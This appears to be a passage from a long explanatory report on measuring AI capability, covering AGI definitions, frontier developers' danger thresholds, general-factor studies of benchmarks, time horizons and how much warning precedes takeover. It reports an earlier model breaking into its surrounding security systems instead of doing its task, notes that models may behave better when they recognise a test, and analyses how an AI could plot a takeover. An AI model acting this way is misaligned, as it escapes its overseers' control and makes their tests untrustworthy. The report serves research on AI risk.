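In 2026 DeepMind researchers proposed part of the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would be kept private, and an independent party would check them.

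This sample would be easier to recruit than a group of specialists for each task, but a system could reach the 99th percentile of educated adults in mathematical reasoning and still be worse than most professional mathematicians. The paper advises further scrutiny of any system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability. It also finds large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. The gap in social cognition matters for assessing takeover risk, because Bostrom's list of superpowers includes social manipulation.

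*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper, uses "superintelligence" in a more demanding sense than the 2023 levels. It defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because people with future technology could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

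An AI that was better than every individual but worse than a large organisation would be superintelligent under the 2023 definition but not under the 2026 one. Shane Legg, who devised universal intelligence with Hutter, worked on both papers. The 2026 definition is closer to what a takeover might require, since an AI would face organisations as well as individuals. But nobody could test it directly, because setting the human score on a single problem with 20,000 experts would take 200,000 person-years of work.

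Genewein and colleagues think their levels can stay vague because universal intelligence is continuous and the important thing is a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. They add that they do not use this measure literally. If they did, its dependence on the choice of reference machine would be a serious problem.

Other writers divide the range differently. *Four Phases of AGI* uses the phases below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent, and graphs them with mock data. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* places OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 at roughly the average human level. Such schemes make discussion easier, but a system with uneven abilities can fit several categories at once.

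### Thresholds for named dangers

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what harm it could do, and its level of general capability is little help with that. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for severe risks and compares elements of those policies, including capability thresholds.

Anthropic's experience supports treating dangers separately. Its first policy, in 2023, used AI Safety Levels, a scale modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) largely replaces these levels with a list of dangers, and for each one it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also set separate thresholds for each danger.

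| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems with no help from people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
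| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Give people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |

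A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not know about, and hardened systems have especially strong protection. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they would have had anyway. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do by itself, while the others depend on who is using the model and what else they could use. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best models of 2023.

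"Additional expected harm" sounds like a quantity, and in principle someone could calculate it:

additional expected harm = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If each success would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, or 200 if only one group tries. These figures are invented, and testing the model could help estimate only the change in each group's chance of success. The threshold also sets no figure for "severe".

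Anthropic has attached numbers to its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress fit into one:

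9 × 9 = 81

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified an earlier wording that readers had found unclear, about five weeks after publishing it. Even with the numbers, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

### From CB-1 to a release decision

Testing CB-1 directly would mean letting students build a weapon, so evaluators have to rely on safer substitutes, such as the quality of a model's advice. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, the company found that its Claude Mythos Preview model had probably crossed CB-1. One reason was that the model could provide specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. This is only indirect evidence about people with basic training, because experts can tell which answers to trust and have the practical skill to use them.

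Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its specialists assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

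A model that crosses the CB-1 threshold can still be sold. Anthropic's safeguards for such models include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the defences, and measures to prevent theft of the model.

CB-2 is much more demanding. To reach it, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes to do what otherwise requires one of a few hundred leading specialists. The resulting weapon must be able to cause a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

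Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The new version is about replacing a leading specialist, which is harder, so a model could meet the old wording but not the new one. Findings from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

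### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of how a developer applies a threshold. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes work on safeguards for every stage of training.

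Astra had a perfect score on an existing benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws in both into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first time any model had received that designation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

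OpenAI reached its conclusion from all the evidence together, not from a cutoff score on a test. The definition was also open to interpretation, because it requires success against "many" critical systems, while the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a developer under more pressure to release a model could use the word "many" to justify waiting for more evidence before deciding that the threshold had been met.

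OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the designation, though at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, partly because Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, without cyber safeguards, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of runs.

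If those results carry over to real use, Astra is more capable than its predecessor but less likely to misuse its abilities without being asked. A capability threshold cannot measure that likelihood. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

### An outside assessment of the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their standard, a developer first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, then pairs a measured sign of danger with a measured safeguard. For example, a developer might promise that if a model completes half the steps of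 a simulated cyberattack, its safeguards will stop 99.9 per cent of attempts at misuse. If the developer could not achieve that, it would have to pause.

The policies fell far short of this standard. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores.

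Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that scoring involved judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, had also helped to write the standard. Their scores predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies, but the main complaint still applies. Google DeepMind states that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

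### Gaps between the thresholds

Thresholds for named dangers avoid arbitrary weights, because nobody has to decide how much hacking counts compared with biology. They also give people information they can act on. Software companies that learn a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level know to look for unknown flaws in their products, but they would not know what to do if they learned only that its IQ was 150.

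A list of thresholds can cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Google DeepMind derives its critical levels from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on looking for unknown risks.

Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Suppose a developer scores hacking and persuasion from 0 to 10 and adds safeguards when either score reaches 9. A model that scores 9 in hacking and 2 in persuasion would trigger the safeguards, but a model that scores 8 in both would not. The second model could be more dangerous, because it could break into a company's computers and talk the staff out of investigating.

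Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels so that a model should not pass a critical level between assessments. If a model reaches an alert threshold and the company thinks the critical level is still distant, it may adjust the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but the people who adjust it work for the company that wants to release the model.

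A company's response to a threshold can also depend on its rivals. Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone, because it argues that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would determine the pace of development. If it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, unless it concluded that it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic could therefore delay or release a model with the same capability, depending on its lead.

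None of these companies has a threshold specifically for takeover. The closest one in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Such systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly commit sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The first two conditions describe how people use the system, so Anthropic could bring a model below the threshold by taking away its access.

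Google DeepMind has a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Reaching the level depends on what the evaluators know as well as on what the model can do, so a more informative test could put an unchanged model back below it. The level is a sensible point to start taking precautions, but like Carlsmith's three conditions, it will include many systems too weak to take over.

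Google DeepMind uses its thresholds for AI research to assess more serious danger from misaligned systems. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Skill at AI research could give early warning, but a model good enough at hacking and persuasion might be able to take over without that skill.

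## Whether AI abilities rise together

Developers test for each danger separately, which takes a lot of work. One score could replace much of that testing if a model's abilities in hacking, biology and persuasion rose together. If they rose independently, developers could learn almost nothing from a high score about a danger the tests had left out. Researchers have tried to settle the question with the methods psychologists use to study g. They treat each AI model as a person taking a set of tests, and use benchmarks (standard collections of questions or tasks) as the tests.

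### General factors in language models

These analyses usually report how much of the variation in models' scores a single factor can explain. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the largest share that one weighted total can explain is

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance in their scores. It would explain 20 per cent even if the tests were unrelated, so the share means little unless it is well above 1/n, where n is the number of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent for human test batteries.

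Early results for language models were higher. Commenters on *There is no IQ for AI* quoted a 2023 paper in which Ilić reported that one factor explained 85 per cent of the variation among 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac then analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variation, and a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. They preferred to call what the benchmarks measured "achievement" because they saw little evidence of reasoning with unfamiliar material.

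Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied only 29 models and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too few abilities. The results may also be compatible, because correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto described the performance of about 100 models in terms of a few underlying capabilities. They found that families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned training computation into those capabilities. They also used simpler tests to predict accurately how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. This helps in judging danger because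 an AI would have to act over many steps to take over, and question-and-answer tests are much cheaper and safer to run than tests of agents.

Newer analyses also find a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explains 75 per cent of the variation in scores across 156 models, and all 10 benchmarks are strongly related to it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90 per cent for 19 major releases. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, using newer benchmarks and filling in missing scores from those of similar models.

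| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | Open LLM Leaderboard | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% |

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted best. Given one right and one wrong answer from held-out data, this structure rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a general factor alone. The general factor therefore accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, but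 each benchmark also measures something of its own.

### Related models, size and release date

Several commenters on *There is no IQ for AI* distrusted these results because many of the models were variants of one another. Anyone can download a model, train it a little further and submit it to the leaderboard as a new entry. Hardy and colleagues agree that this is a problem. It makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards whichever model families have the most entries. A thousand variants of ten models may contain little more information about how abilities correlate than the original ten.

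This is a good reason not to take the exact percentages seriously, but it does not explain away the pattern. The 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* were major releases from different companies and still gave the highest share.

That sample has another weakness, which is that later models are better at nearly everything. If researchers gave vocabulary and arithmetic tests to children aged 5 to 15, they would find a strong correlation simply because the older children had learned more of both. For two equally variable abilities that improve together over time,

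overall correlation = (B + r × W) / (B + W)

where W is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) among models of the same date, r is the correlation among those models, and B is the variance that comes from shared progress. Suppose r is only 0.2, but B is four times W. The overall correlation is then 0.84.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* checks for this by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date. The general factor's share falls from 90 to 77 per cent, so models that are unusually good at one thing for their date still tend to be unusually good at others. The paper also suggests that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when its share on a set of four benchmarks fell to 64 per cent. That figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

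A model's size has an effect similar to that of its release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a stand-in for the model's size. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* similarly suggested that AI systems have no general factor apart from raw computation.

Model size does not fully explain why abilities rise together, though. *BenchScope* (2026) compared six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that all 15 pairs were still positively correlated after controlling for size. The correlation between competition mathematics and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, fell from about 0.5 to 0.32. But among the models with 14 to 35 billion parameters in a selected group of 188, that correlation was −0.68, so models that did better at mathematics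 usually did worse on MuSR.

Some negative correlations that look like trade-offs between abilities are only a result of arithmetic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that the correlations left after removing the general factor average −0.24, and it describes the general factor as suppressing specialised abilities. But when five benchmarks count almost equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the average remaining correlation would be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, for almost any set of models. The two pairs of benchmarks that stayed clearly positively correlated are more informative. One pair tests hard mathematics and science, and the other tests simpler arithmetic and coding.

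*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the average correlation between document tasks falls from 0.66 to 0.09 after controlling for each model's performance on the other tasks. The paper calls the tasks "largely independent" after this adjustment, but the same fall would occur if a general factor caused most of the original correlation.

Whether to remove the effects of release date and model size depends on the prediction. They should stay in when predicting whether next year's larger models will be better at hacking, because shared progress makes that likely. Someone comparing the hacking ability of two similar models released this month should remove them, and may then find that the general score doesn't help.

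### Why the abilities go together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of the work at once.

The evidence for the contingent world comes partly from a second, much smaller factor in the same data. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the factor is borderline statistically significant.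 It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, though that material could turn out to improve other abilities too.

The difference matters for safety. In a contingent world, a developer could choose not to train a model for a dangerous ability and expect that ability to lag behind. This would be easier for knowledge of nerve agents than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as the programming that customers pay for. In a deep world, the dangerous ability would develop along with the useful ones even if the developer didn't train for it. Testing models on something developers had never trained them for could help show which world we are in, but it is hard to know what a model has seen in training.

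### How Epoch AI fits its Capabilities Index

Epoch AI relies on these correlations for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. An index is useful because benchmarks become outdated. Every new model may now pass a test that separated good models from bad ones in 2021, and every model from 2021 would have scored zero on a test that is hard today.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link tests through the models that took more than one of them, much as a school could compare two exams if some pupils had sat both. For model m on benchmark b, they assume that

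expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. This is the curve from item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

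The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4 would be expected to score 17 per cent and GPT-5 93 per cent.

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers resemble IQs but are not based on a human population, so a score of 150 does not mean that GPT-5 is smarter than almost everyone. Nor does it mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with others, and that scores can shift slightly as new results come in.

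Epoch AI also says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* rightly objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the overall score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions would be the same. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a very specialised model can get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. Epoch AI now draws on 41 benchmarks and publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering.

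Despite these limits, one number describes the data well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation, though they had fitted the index to the same scores. The errors also followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than expected on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models doing worse than expected at identifying places from images while Google's Gemini models did better.

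### Time horizons and success rates

The research organisation METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

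Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted time horizons well, explaining 85 per cent of the variation in the horizons' logarithms. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The close fit supports the idea that abilities rise together, because it relates a broad set of tests to long practical tasks. However, both measures cover several years of rapid progress, which would make almost any two measures of AI agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns about this effect, and gives METR's data, which run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, as an example.

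A 50 per cent horizon of four hours does not mean that people can rely on a model for four hours of work. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, a simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/k). With k = 1 and h = 4 hours, it is one hour, and the 99 per cent horizon is under two and a half minutes. With k = 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two models with the same headline figure could therefore differ greatly in how dependable they are.

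The success rate that matters for danger depends on what happens when the AI fails. An AI trying to break into a company's computers may be able to try again, and five independent attempts with a 50 per cent chance each give it a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once. An AI plotting in secret might reveal itself with one mistake. If its plan had ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would work about 11 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent horizon could greatly overstate the danger from the plotting AI and understate the danger from the hacking AI.

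### Uneven profiles beside human ones

A single score works much less well when it has to compare people with AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but score near chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both groups.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each AI model and each group of people four scores. It describes the position in late August 2026:

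| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, hard mathematics | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering tests | Simple science and reading questions | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

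The four scores predicted results left out of the fitting much better than one score did. But the data are thin, with results for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. The method also had to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs put the human groups in different places. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles but close to passing every human group on agentic tasks.

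A strong general factor can exist despite this unevenness. If each new generation of models improved equally at science and at puzzles, the two abilities would correlate perfectly across models, even if the models started far above people at one and far below them at the other. The severe gaps in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025 are not evidence against a general factor either, because a factor describes which models are better than others, and a weakness shared by every model does not affect it.

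For a takeover, how abilities combine may matter more than how they correlate. The four-score method assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also tried a version in which a task requires all of its skills at once, but the computation did not converge. A takeover might well require all of its skills at once, and a high total score could then hide the one weakness that made the system safe.

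### Predicting dangerous abilities

Knowledge that could help people make weapons seems to rise with ordinary scientific knowledge. WMDP tests for this weapons-related knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In the analysis with four scores, its chemistry and biology sections measure the same ability as GPQA, so a model's general science results should be a good guide to its WMDP results.

| Test | Experts in the field | Best AI model |
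|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 43% | 81% |
| WMDP biology | 61% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 81% | 95% |

These scores are a poor guide to when models become dangerous. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that every model since 2023 on its science scale scored above the human groups, and attributes this mostly to breadth of recall. Yet in September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 was still below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Models outscored experts on the exam years before a developer had to consider whether they could do the experts' work. An exam leaves out much of that work, such as getting a procedure to succeed in a laboratory.

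Hacking is different because testers can let a model attack a real system in a sealed environment and see whether it gets in. A general score could understate or overstate a particular model's hacking ability. Hacking has more in common with long coding tasks than with visual puzzles, so an index that includes both may underrate the hacking ability of a model with the "Claudiness" profile. A score for software engineering alone should be a better guide, though a model trained to write secure programs may still be poor at breaking into them.

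A general score could give more warning of a dangerous ability if the two were strongly correlated. Suppose that the average level of AI models rises by one standard deviation of the general factor each year, and that the factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in the dangerous ability. In 90 per cent of models, that ability would then be within about 11 months of the level the general score predicts. If the factor explained only half of the variation, the margin would be about 20 months. These figures assume that the dangerous ability behaves like the abilities measured by existing benchmarks. If developers trained for it specifically, it could be much further ahead.

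A general score is therefore most useful for deciding when to test for dangerous abilities. If a new model scores far higher than its predecessors, a developer has good reason to repeat every test, including those the previous model failed badly. A small rise in the score would not be a good reason to skip them.

### Fewer partial dangers as warnings

One reply to *There is no IQ for AI* says the hope for a warning shot requires both that AI become able to do moderately dangerous things before it can take over the world and that people notice in time. The reply argues that a strong general factor makes the first requirement less likely to be met. If hacking, deception and long-term planning all improve together, an AI may gain the last ability it needs for a takeover soon after the first, leaving people little time to see any of these abilities alone.

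The reply uses this argument against the post, which says people expect warnings because they believe AI has an IQ. The more strongly they believe this, the fewer isolated dangers they should expect.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a takeover requires several abilities, each of which becomes strong enough at a date that varies with a standard deviation of two years around the same average. If ρ is the correlation between the dates, the expected gap between the first and last ability is

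gap = d × 2 years × √(1 − ρ)

where d is a standard statistical constant, 1.69 for three abilities and 3.08 for ten.

| Correlation between dates | Expected gap for three abilities | Expected gap for ten abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.75 | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 | None | None |

The argument is correct that a stronger correlation between abilities shortens the warning time, but even a correlation of 0.75 leaves about half of it. The warning time disappears only when the correlation is nearly perfect, and the factor studies do not find one that strong. At the correlations researchers measure, some partial dangers should still appear first.

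The model also assumes that every ability becomes sufficient at about the same average date. But dangers differ in difficulty. In the reply's example, finding a few software flaws for a ransomware attack should be much easier than seizing control of the world. Even if all abilities rose in perfect step, the easier crime would become possible first. The delay between the two would be the difference in difficulty divided by the speed of progress. Suppose a takeover is harder than a major ransomware attack by the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is 1.05 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. They estimate that the best models have gained about 0.69 units a year since April 2024. At that speed, the delay would be about 18 months. At four times that speed, it would be less than five months.

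Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed, and the researchers recommend using it only to prompt further investigation.

If AI abilities were strongly correlated, we could learn more about danger from scores on harmless tests of science and programming, and less from accidents. A government could then estimate the danger before any system had hurt anyone, but it would have to act on a score with a substantial false-alarm rate. If abilities were weakly correlated, the first warning would more likely be a damaging cyberattack or a clumsy attempt at deception. Such an incident would be easier to explain to voters but less useful for predicting which ability would come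 next.

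## How wide the human range is

How much warning a score can provide also depends on how long AI stays near the human level. If machines take decades to go from matching a poor human performer to matching the best, people will work alongside mediocre machines for years and can prepare for better ones. If they take only weeks, people will have little time left to prepare once a machine scores at the bottom of the human range. Much of the debate concerns a drawing that Yudkowsky used in his lectures.

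### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew two lines to represent intelligence. The first showed how he thought people see it in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second, which he preferred, placed a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and continued right to imaginary minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter.

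His main argument was that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, perhaps with a few "engine tweaks" in Einstein's case, while a much larger change separates both of them from a chimp. He wrote that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. He also thought minds could be much more intelligent than Einstein's, because evolution shaped human brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. His examples of such minds came from science fiction, and he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

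When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the essay, Anna Salamon explained how both men could have a point. A scale could measure how much design effort it takes to build a mind or what the mind can accomplish. She wrote that the gap between chimps and people is obviously larger than the gap among people when measured by design effort, but less obviously so when measured by accomplishments.

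Yudkowsky accepted the distinction, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He pointed out that anyone can choose an accomplishment that favours Einstein, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. Accomplishments also depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, he would look much less intelligent than the other.

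The drawing has no units or dates, but Bostrom added a claim about timing in a 2015 talk, according to the transcript in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimp, and many more to reach a village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", he said, referring to a leading theoretical physicist.

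### Two points a year

In *Superintelligence FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) used numbers to make the consequences easier to see. He imagined an IQ scale extended to include animals, and warned in capital letters that IQ does not actually work this way. He supposed that computers are as smart as rats in 2020 and gain two points a year. He then repeated the exercise with a scale that places people closer together, as Yudkowsky's drawing does.

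| Mind | Wide scale | Year AI reaches it | Compressed scale | Year AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot | 340 | 2185 | 110 | 2060 |

(Alexander's own dates for the wide scale are five years later from the chimp onwards, apparently because of a slip in arithmetic.)

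On the wide scale, people have 50 years between an AI of average human ability and one that matches Einstein, compared with one year on the compressed scale. Alexander favoured the compressed scale because evolution took about 50 million years to get from rat-like animals to chimps but only about 5 million to get from chimps to humans, and no further evolution was needed to produce Einstein. But he didn't calculate the scale from those figures. If 50 million years are worth 30 points, 5 million are worth three, which would put the average human at 63 instead of 98. Evolution also wasn't aimed at intelligence, so the time it took is a doubtful guide to how long engineers will need.

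Both scales convert a distance in ability directly into a distance in time, and leave out the distance in compute that connects them. If more effective compute is what makes AI better, then

years to cross the range = orders of magnitude across the range / orders of magnitude gained per year

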